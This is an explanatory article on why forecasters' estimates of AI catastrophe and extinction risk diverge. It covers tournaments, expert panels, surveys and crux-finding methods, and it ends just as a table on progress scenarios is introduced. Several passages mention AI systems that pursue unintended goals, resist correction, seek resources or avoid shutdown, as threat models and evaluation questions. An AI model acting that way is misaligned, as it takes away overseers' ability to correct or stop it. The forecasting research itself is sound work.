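# Why forecasters disagree about AI risk: AI progress, economic impact and worldview

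## The forecasts and how far apart they are

Forecasting the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating the probability of harm from AI systems, including events that would kill a large share of humanity. Forecasters consider several ways such an event could happen. People might use AI to make weapons or attack critical infrastructure, an AI system that runs something vital might fail, or a highly capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction. No such event has happened, so researchers can't calculate a probability from past cases. They have to ask people for their judgment instead, and people who have studied the same arguments give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

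The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) interprets a 25% figure given by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as a probability of human extinction within the next few decades. The institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022. Among the participants with the best forecasting records, half put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% or lower.

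Superforecasters and domain experts supply most of the forecasts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions, mostly geopolitical ones, such as whether a ceasefire will hold until the summer. Domain experts are people whom researchers chose for their knowledge of AI or another risk. Nobody in either group has a record on questions that resolve in 2100.

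The institute's studies define a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which at today's population means more than 800 million deaths. Perhaps no event in recorded history has reached that mark, as the blog Astral Codex Ten remarked in *The Extinction Tournament*. The organizers of the 2022 tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 surviving humans. Existential catastrophe is a broader term, which in a 2023 collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters (described in the next section) meant either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of population or economic output. None of these definitions covers an AI system taking permanent control of the world's governments while most people live on in reasonable comfort, although many of the people who worry about AI have something like that in mind.

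### The 2022 tournament

From June through October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on the same 59 questions. The experts specialized in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk or the general study of existential risk. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. The organizers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

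It is difficult to pay forecasters for accuracy when the answer won't be known until 2100. For the long-run questions, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The idea is that if everyone expects the others to think carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to make one's own best guess at the truth. But the method rewards knowing colleagues' opinions, and those colleagues can all be wrong in the same way.

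The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. For extinction from AI by the same date, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring, the median for extinction was 0.088%, almost 300 times lower than Amodei's figure.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 survey paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives 95% confidence intervals for the tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI. The superforecasters' interval runs from 0.10% to 0.75% and the AI experts' from 0.49% to 10%. The two overlap slightly, so the eightfold difference between the medians is a rough figure. Experts on nuclear and biological risk had a median of 2%, with an interval from 1% to about 4%, entirely above the superforecasters'. They had no special knowledge of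 AI, yet their median was close to the AI experts', so technical knowledge of AI cannot fully explain the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

The two groups also disagreed more about AI catastrophe than about catastrophe in general. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median forecast for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters, a ratio of a little over two. For AI alone, the ratio was almost six. Because the all-cause totals include AI, the groups were presumably closer together on the remaining risks, which are mostly nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) nearly twice as likely as an AI one. For extinction, the ratios were much closer to each other, at six for all causes (6% against 1%) and eight for AI.

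One likely reason for the wider gap is that nuclear weapons and pandemics have histories. Forecasters who disagree about the future can still start from the same record of arsenals, near misses and death tolls. AI had no such record in 2022. Forecasters first had to judge whether anyone would build machines capable of such harm, a question already settled for nuclear weapons, and then what those machines would do. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, later guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. He said many fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of the hype that had disappointed people before. This is one participant's impression and nobody measured it, but the timing is consistent with it, since forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before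 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Few participants in the persuasion tournament changed their minds, despite the money on offer, and the groups ended about as far apart as they had begun. McCluskey thought that the discussions had mostly run dry after a couple of weeks, out of nearly three months, and that the organizers should have focused them on a few central questions instead of spreading them too thinly over 59. If he is right, the failure to converge is weaker evidence that the participants were stubborn than it seems.

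The two groups mostly agreed on priorities, despite the gap in their probabilities. When the organizers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters' final answers put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when the question was how to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks.

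### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now collects forecasts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel had 339 experts at launch: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, at organizations as different as RAND, Brookings and AI Now. More than half of the computer scientists and about four in five of the economists were professors. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also take the survey.

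The panel forecast catastrophic risk between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. These estimates don't assume a particular pace of AI progress, and the experts gave quite different ones when asked to assume slow or rapid progress. For a catastrophe from any cause, they gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

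The 2022 tournament drew its AI experts largely from fields concerned with existential risk, whereas LEAP's experts include economists and policy analysts who may never have worked on the subject. The difference between the 12% forecast in 2022 and the 5% forecast in 2026 therefore can't show that experts became less alarmed while AI improved enormously, and they probably didn't. The near-term forecasts don't show a decline either. The 2022 experts gave 0.35% for the eight years to the end of 2030, and the 2026 experts gave almost as much for the four and a half years that were left.

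*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute's own summary of the survey, gives only the experts' medians for a catastrophe of this size, so it does not show whether the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters has lasted. It does give both groups' answers about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Here the order is reversed, with the median superforecaster at 70% and the median expert at 62%. (The public said 35%.) So superforecasters do not think AI is harmless. Forecasters on the panel disagreed about whether a disaster would grow to the point of killing a tenth of humanity, and some of them expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules into force first.

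The institute has also begun asking AI models the catastrophe questions. It reported that on September 10, 2026, the median answer of four leading models was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is almost the same as the AI experts' forecast in 2022. The models' forecasts also differed from one another, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

### Why the headline numbers do not line up

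Other studies of AI risk have produced very different figures. In June 2026 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a study of 272 experts, who came from 37 countries according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The researchers used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which panelists answer, see a summary of the others' answers, and answer again. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI in any form by 2030 at 0.3%.

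Most of that difference comes from the word "catastrophic," which the MIT researchers applied to harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of democratic norms or privacy. A million deaths is less than one eight-hundredth of LEAP's threshold, and the other two harms need not kill anyone. The 18-risk figure is also a conditional forecast, meaning it applies only if nobody adds any precautions. In a second scenario, where governments and companies take cost-effective precautions, the probability of catastrophic harm stayed above 10% for inequality and unemployment, which are among the 24 risks.

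LEAP's question about the smaller disaster is more comparable, since it has the same $100 billion threshold. The experts' answers imply a chance of roughly 16% to 25% by 2031, depending on whether the institute's "one-in-four" figure for that date assumes that the event happens at all. A real difference may remain, because the MIT panel put 10% or more on each of 18 risks separately, but it is far smaller than the thirtyfold gap in the headlines.

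In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. LEAP's figure for 2100 is also 5%, but the match is a coincidence. Unlike LEAP's question, the survey's question set no deadline or death count, and it assumed a technology that some forecasters do not expect this century.

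| Source | Who answered | What they judged | By when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2100 | Median 12% |
| LEAP, from the Forecasting Research Institute | Experts on AI, economics and policy | AI catastrophe, same threshold | 2100 | Median 5% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 272 experts on AI risk | A million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a comparable harm, for each of 24 risks | 2030 | Mean of 10% or more for 18 risks |
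| Grace and colleagues | Authors of AI research | "Extremely bad" outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | No date | Median 5%, mean 9% |

The last column mixes two kinds of average. The median is the middle answer, with half the group above and half below. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number, so a few very high ones pull it up. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. Answers about AI risk are lopsided in this way, because nobody can go below zero while a minority goes very high, so a study that reports means will look more alarming than one that reports medians of the same answers. The choice can also hide or create a trend. Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

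Medians have a weakness too. Because people answer in round numbers, a small difference between two groups' answers can produce a large difference between their medians. In the same survey, the researchers asked one random group for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. They asked another group for the probability that this will happen because people cannot control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely, yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance was 47% in the first group and 51% in the second.

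Wording can affect answers far more than that among people who have not thought about the question before. The organizers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed the general public about extinction. The median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which used odds instead of percentages and offered different example values. Experts' answers presumably vary less with wording, but the difference between a 3% and a 5% from separate studies is still too small to read much into.

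### Percentage points and ratios

Even when two groups answer the same question in the same format, one can compare their forecasts by subtracting the probabilities, which gives a gap in percentage points, or by dividing them, which gives a ratio. The tournament's medians for AI catastrophe show that these two measures can give very different impressions of the gap.

| AI catastrophe by | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | Gap in points | Ratio |
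|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 | 35 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.27 | 6.8 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.87 | 5.6 |

The gap between the groups' forecasts in percentage points is 29 times as large for 2100 as for 2030, but the ratio between their forecasts is only about a sixth as large.

Percentage points are the better measure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected harm is probability times damage. A catastrophe is defined as killing at least 800 million people. At that minimum, the 9.87-point gap between the groups for 2100 corresponds to about 80 million expected deaths, and the 0.34-point gap for 2030 to under 3 million. The same arithmetic helps explain why the superforecasters wanted to put extra money into AI risk, since even their 2.13% forecast implies 17 million expected deaths.

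Ratios show better than differences in percentage points how much evidence it would take to bring one person round to another's view. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of an event by the strength of the new evidence, meaning how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. A superforecaster would need evidence with a strength of about 6.3 to go from 2.13% to 12%, while going from 45% to 55%, almost the same number of points, takes a strength of only 1.5. When probabilities are small, the ratio between them is close to the strength required, so the 35-fold gap between 0.01% and 0.35% reflects a deep difference in how two people see the world, even though it is trivial in points.

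Where LEAP's experts fall between the superforecasters and the AI experts also depends on whether the gaps are measured in percentage points or ratios. Their 5% forecast for 2100 is 2.9 points above the 2022 superforecasters' figure and 7 points below the AI experts' figure, so it is much closer in points to the superforecasters' figure. In ratios it is halfway between the two, because it is about 2.4 times the superforecasters' figure and the AI experts' figure is about 2.4 times LEAP's.

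Whether disagreement is measured as a ratio or in percentage points matters most to anyone trying to find out what would bring two forecasters together. Suppose one gives 0.1% and the other 20%, and news doubles the first forecast but doesn't change the second. The ratio between them falls from 200 to 100, while the gap shrinks only from 19.9 to 19.8 percentage points.

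## How to test what drives a disagreement

Two forecasters who disagree about AI risk will usually disagree about other things too, such as how fast AI will progress or how governments will respond. A belief explains the gap in their risk estimates only if they differ on it and it changes their estimates. For example, they might disagree about whether an AI system will write a prize-winning novel by 2030. If neither would revise a risk estimate on learning the answer, their disagreement about the novel doesn't explain why one of them says 0.1% and the other says 20%. A belief that both hold with the same confidence doesn't explain the gap either, however much it affects their estimates.

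Checking both conditions requires conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event happens. A forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if AI progress is rapid and at 5% if it isn't. The difference between the two numbers shows how much that forecaster's estimate of the risk depends on the speed of AI progress.

### Splitting a gap in two

The law of total probability, a basic rule of probability theory, connects conditional forecasts to an overall estimate. Write U for the catastrophe and C for some other event, such as rapid progress, and read P(U | C) as the probability of U if C happens. Then

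P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

An overall estimate is therefore an average of the estimates for the two cases, in which each case counts in proportion to its probability.

In an invented example, forecaster A thinks rapid progress is 60% likely and puts the risk at 30% if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, which makes the overall risk 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. Forecaster B thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and puts the risk at 1% if it happens and 0.1% if it doesn't, which makes the overall risk 0.28%. Their forecasts differ by 19.72 percentage points. Swapping their probabilities of rapid progress, while leaving their other estimates unchanged, shows how much of that difference comes from their views on speed.

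| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A with B's view of speed | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| B with A's view of speed | 60% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.64% |
| B | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% |

If A adopts B's view of speed, the gap shrinks by 10 points, or about half. If B adopts A's view, it shrinks by 0.36 points, or less than 2%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because rapid progress adds 25 points to A's estimate of the risk and only 0.9 to B's.

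A reasonable compromise is to average the two results, which comes to the same thing as this formula:

Part due to speed = (difference in P(C)) × (average effect of C on the two risk estimates)

Here that is 0.4 × (25 + 0.9) / 2 = 5.18 points, or about 26% of the gap. The remaining 74% comes from what A and B think AI would do at any given speed. Because the formula is a product, it gives zero if A and B agree about C or if C makes no difference to either of their risk estimates. The result can be negative when the person with the higher risk estimate has the more reassuring view of C. In that case, agreeing about C would widen the gap.

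The result is different on a ratio scale. A's 20% is 71 times B's 0.28%. If A adopts B's view of speed, A's estimate halves, and if B adopts A's view, B's estimate rises by a factor of 2.3. Speed thus accounts for a factor of a little over two, and the conditional risks account for the remaining factor of about 33. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count equally, speed explains roughly 18% of the gap (16% if A adopts B's view and 19% if B adopts A's). Measured in points, speed explains either half of the disagreement or almost none of it, depending on who adopts whose view. A claim that timelines explain the dispute over AI risk therefore means little unless readers know whose beliefs are changing and which scale is used.

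### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned forecasters

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for such beliefs among real forecasters. They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what evidence would change each side's mind, in April and May 2023.

The 11 skeptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and stood out for the quality of their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organizers wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%, and started from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Several of the concerned participants also had strong records on short-run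 forecasts, so the study did not simply compare skilled forecasters with AI specialists.

The project lasted eight weeks. The organizers asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Skeptics had extra reading on the case for AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Most discussion took place on a private online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one member of the other group. The pair had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers should change someone's estimate of AI risk. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

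Participants and organizers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into 33 precise questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, except for four questions that got about an hour each. All but one would resolve by 2030.

After all this, the groups were still nearly as far apart. The median skeptic put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. The gap between the medians narrowed from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and their ratio fell from 250 to about 167.

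Little of even this modest convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because AI risk was getting new attention from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4. Another had looked into how often other human species died out after *Homo sapiens* arrived, and found the record less bleak than expected. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one made a change only to correct a typing error.

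Estimates also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. The skeptics' first estimates ranged from one in a billion to 3%, and the concerned group's from 4% to 65%. The most worried skeptic was much closer to the least worried member of the concerned group than to most other skeptics.

Part of the dispute might have been about whether AI could kill everyone, so the organizers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. The ratio is far smaller than for existential catastrophe, but the 31-point gap is still large, and doubts about whether AI could kill the last survivors can't explain it.

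### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues set out four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed:

- They had engaged too little with each other or misunderstood each other's arguments, or the participants were not good enough.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things in the longer run.
- They had different worldviews, and AI was only one place where these showed.

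The researchers found substantial evidence that different long-run expectations help explain the disagreement, mainly because the groups' estimates were much closer for a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Their evidence on worldviews consists of observations about how participants argued, such as how much they trusted theoretical reasoning or historical precedent. They designed most of the project around the first two hypotheses, which it tested best.

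Misunderstanding might have explained the disagreement. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had suggested that many people in the 2022 tournament had never really encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions probably wasn't enough to absorb them. The collaboration gave 22 people much more time on a single subject. In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group described the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The skeptics could explain why AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, may be technically hard, and why competition might make companies careless.

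The skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out at least one important argument, that survival would require many things to go right. This was the first item on the concerned group's own list, and it is the mirror image of the skeptics' favorite argument. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online account of the project pointed out the omission. The organizers never asked participants directly whether the other side had understood them, and some volunteered that it hadn't.

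Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first hypothesis "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can restate an argument accurately without seeing why it convinces people. Still, if ignorance of the arguments had caused the 250-fold gap, 80 hours of reading and debate should have moved the median skeptic by more than 0.02 percentage points.

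### Measuring what an answer is worth

To test whether different expectations for 2030 explained the gap, the researchers needed a way to score cruxes. A question can be a poor crux because its answer wouldn't matter or because the answer is already nearly certain. The value of information accounts for both by measuring how much one person should expect the answer to change their belief.

The calculation starts from three numbers that each participant supplied for each question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, an online repository with the study's data and code, lists them: the person's current risk estimate P(U), the probability P(C) that the answer is yes, and the risk estimate P(U | C) if it is. The researchers worked out the risk estimate for a no from the law of total probability:

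P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

They then measured each possible change of belief with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Suppose the answer moves someone from probability q to probability p. If p is right, KL is the improvement the person can expect in their log score, a measure of accuracy based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

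KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. The value of information is the average of the two possible changes, weighted by the probability of each answer:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

For example, a concerned forecaster might put the risk at 25% and the chance of a yes at 20%. A yes would lower the risk estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The divergence is 0.0536 for a yes and 0.0025 for a no, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127.

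That number is hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues compared it with the value of a perfect question, one whose answer reveals for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, the perfect question is worth 0.244, so the crux in the example is worth about 5% of it. That is close to the median of 5.3% for each concerned participant's best crux. For skeptics, the median was 9.5%.

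A score of 5% makes a question sound weaker than it is. The answer in the example would move the forecaster by 7.5 percentage points on average, a fifth of the 37.5 points that the perfect question would. The score is lower than a fifth because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change, so a moderate change scores disproportionately less than a jump to certainty. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought that going from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than going from 15% to 18%, and a measure in percentage points would give almost no weight to the skeptics' changes of mind.

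Comparing a question with a perfect one also matters because confident forecasters can't expect to change their estimates much. A forecaster at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since their possible future estimates have to average 0.1%. Even the perfect question is worth only 0.0034 to that forecaster, about a seventieth of its value to someone at 25%. Small expected changes among skeptics are therefore partly due to arithmetic and are weak evidence of stubbornness.

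### Measuring whether an answer would bring two people together

A question can be very informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. The researchers used a second measure, the value of discrimination, for how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between a pair. They defined the disagreement D between someone at probability a and someone at b as KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), which is what each would gain in log score by adopting the other's view if the other is right. This simplifies to

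D = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

where the odds of a are a / (1 − a). D thus multiplies the gap in percentage points by the logarithm of a ratio, and so combines the two ways of comparing forecasts. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected after the answer:

VOD = D now − (w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C)

The researchers calculated the weight w, a compromise between the pair's probabilities of a yes, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the answer should bring the two closer together.

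By this measure, the best shared crux was about tests of dangerous capabilities. The question was whether METR (an organization that evaluates AI models, then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication effectively, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, this question (in its ten-minute or one-hour version) would narrow the disagreement more than any other due by 2030. No other question came first for more than seven pairs.

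The researchers illustrated the effect with the middle pair in their ranking, a skeptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

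The compromise probability of a yes is 22.17%. With that weight, D falls by 5.35%, from about 0.49 to 0.47. Rosenberg and colleagues take 5.35% off the original gap of 22.7 points and report that it narrows to 21.48. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives 21.67, a narrowing of about one point. Either way, around 95% of this pair's disagreement remains, even with the best shared crux the project found.

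The gap narrows only if evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried. If they find the capabilities, Yael becomes more worried, Blake barely moves, and the gap widens by more than seven points. Yael can't expect to become less worried on balance, because Yael's two conditional estimates average back to 22.9%. The expected gap still narrows because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's view that the capabilities are less likely to appear.

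Two people who agree on how likely a yes is therefore can't expect the answer to bring their risk estimates closer in percentage points. The same condition applies in the example of A and B, and its formula gives a similar result here. Blake and Yael differ by 16.5 points on the crux, and its average effect on their risk estimates is about 5.6 points, so it explains 0.9 points of the gap between those estimates, or 4%.

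The same question matters far more for a pair who strongly disagree about its answer. Flint, a skeptic, gave a yes a 1% chance, while Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55% and would lower their own forecast of AI risk from 30% to about 24% after a no. The answer should remove 23% of their disagreement. Testing a crux on a typical pair can therefore understate how much it matters to some of the people who disagree.

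Answering other questions would push the groups further apart. The organizers asked whether the United States would adopt at least four of twelve AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The median concerned participant thought this 65% likely and the median skeptic 15%. All the concerned participants would worry less if it happened, whereas the median skeptic's estimate would stay the same. If the skeptics are right and the country doesn't adopt that many, the concerned group will become more worried, so the expected disagreement in the median pair rises by 7%. Some of the concerned group's optimism about policy was keeping its risk estimates down and narrowing the gap.

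### Which questions would move each group

The table below shows the value of several top questions to the median member of each group, as a share of the perfect question's value.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 2.43% | 0% |
| Will two major powers be formally at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
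| Will experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Will evaluators find the dangerous capabilities (one-hour version)? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will top superforecasters expect a technology able to cause human extinction by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |
| Will developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power? | 0.38% | 0.04% |
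| Will AI sway a democratic election on its own initiative? | 0.09% | 0.03% |

Each group's top question was whether people who think like its own members would change their minds. Beyond that, the concerned group mostly wanted to know whether anyone can solve alignment. A convincing theoretical solution would lower its median risk estimate to 2%, but the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change. Skeptics cared more about whether a technology could kill everyone and whether AI does something alarming in the real world. These differences fit their arguments, since many skeptics thought extinction was too hard to cause and distrusted untested theory.

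Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that, apart from the questions about peers, the two groups' top cruxes had nothing in common. But this depends on ranking the questions by raw value of information, which puts the dangerous-capabilities question eighth for the skeptics. Ranking by share of the perfect question's value puts it second for them. It is in the concerned group's top five on either ranking, so both groups had reason to care about it.

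A yes to this question would also raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant would stay at about 25%. The ratio between the groups would fall from 250 to 25, though the gap in points would hardly change. The question scores low for skeptics because the median skeptic gave a yes only a 1% chance. Such unlikely events, which the researchers call red flags, are useful to someone looking for warning signs, even though they rank low by expected change.

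The median member of each group placed no value on several popular topics of debate, including whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release and whether AI would become a partisan issue. For another topic, the wording was probably the reason. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist shutdown, but they gave no weight to whether four peer-reviewed examples would appear. One participant remarked that such a demonstration wouldn't be very difficult.

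### How far to trust the rankings

With 11 people in each group, chance could easily have changed the questions' ranking. The researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the existing participants, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores. A few of the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. The skeptics' top question beat each of its rivals in about 75% of the draws, but the order of many other questions was mostly noise. The organizers had also picked participants for their extreme views and willingness to collaborate, so the results may not apply to the many people whose estimates lie between 1% and 10%, who might well have different cruxes.

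Most of the conditional forecasts took only ten minutes, and at least one reversed direction when people had longer. The organizers asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median answer among concerned participants was 37%, well above their usual estimate. After about an hour's work, the median was 17%, below the usual estimate, so the disasters now slightly lowered the forecast risk instead of raising it. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, an essay that discusses this study among others, asks what anyone can learn from even top practitioners' forecasts without the model of the world behind them. This objection is especially strong for the ten-minute questions, because the organizers did not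 collect detailed reasons for them.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as statements about cause and effect. A forecaster who says that risk would be higher if Congress passed strict AI laws may still think the laws helpful, because their passage would suggest that something frightening had happened first. Most participants seem to have answered this way, considering everything the event would imply about the world.

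Forecasters asked to assume the same event may imagine different versions of it, depending on what they already believe. If the event is that an AI system resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine a system fighting off a government, while a skeptic may imagine a minor lab result that barely fits the wording. They would then give different conditional risks even if they would react identically to the same real event. This makes it hard to separate disagreement about what will happen from disagreement about what would follow, and any attempt to divide the gap between their forecasts into parts relies on that distinction.

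People also may not revise their estimates the way they say they will. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had begun to take notice.

The 2030 deadline also limits the findings. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, an earlier paper on forecasting tournaments, warned that short-run questions help with long-run risks only if the events they describe are precursors to those risks. The one question with a later deadline, on whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year by 2070, was nearly four times as informative for the median concerned participant as the best question for 2030, but almost uninformative for the median skeptic.

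Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the near-term indicators they examined don't explain most of the disagreement. Their data support the narrower claim that no single near-term question explains much of it for a typical pair. They never asked what participants would think if several cruxes came true together. Five questions that each explain 5% of the gap might together explain a quarter of it, or not much more than 5% if they all measure the same thing, such as how soon AI becomes able to act without human help.

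## The pace of AI progress

An obvious possible reason forecasters disagree about AI risk is that they expect AI to progress at different speeds. If AI becomes far more capable within a few years, governments will have little time to write rules for it, and safety researchers will have little time to study the problems they need to fix. If the same capabilities take fifty years to arrive, people can find many of the dangers in weaker systems first. On this account, forecasters who put the risk at 20% and those who put it at 0.1% may expect similar systems and disagree mainly about when they will arrive.

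But time to prepare matters only if there is a danger. Someone who thinks that highly capable AI will do what its owners want, or that it could never kill hundreds of millions of people, has little reason to care whether it arrives in 2030 or 2060. Institutions may also react faster when the technology moves faster. Three concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration had lowered their estimates for roughly this reason.

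The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in LEAP's survey of May and June 2026 gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive didn't meet the question's criteria, because Anthropic had already released both models. People who worry about the speed of AI progress fear that even a government that acts quickly may act after the event.

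### Risk under slow and rapid progress

LEAP tests how much the speed of AI progress matters to forecasters by asking them to assume a particular scenario. Murphy and colleagues wrote three scenarios, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Each describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not many people use it. A capability counts only if it is reliable and costs no more than a human professional.

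In the slow-progress scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can review scientific literature as well as a good PhD student but rarely finds a new solution to a hard problem. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In some homes, a robot can make coffee and load the dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. It writes prize-winning novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer treatments on its own. The moderate scenario lies between the two. Since AI might advance quickly in one field and slowly in another, panelists choose whichever scenario fits best overall.

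The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe in the slowest and fastest scenarios, and without any assumption about speed.
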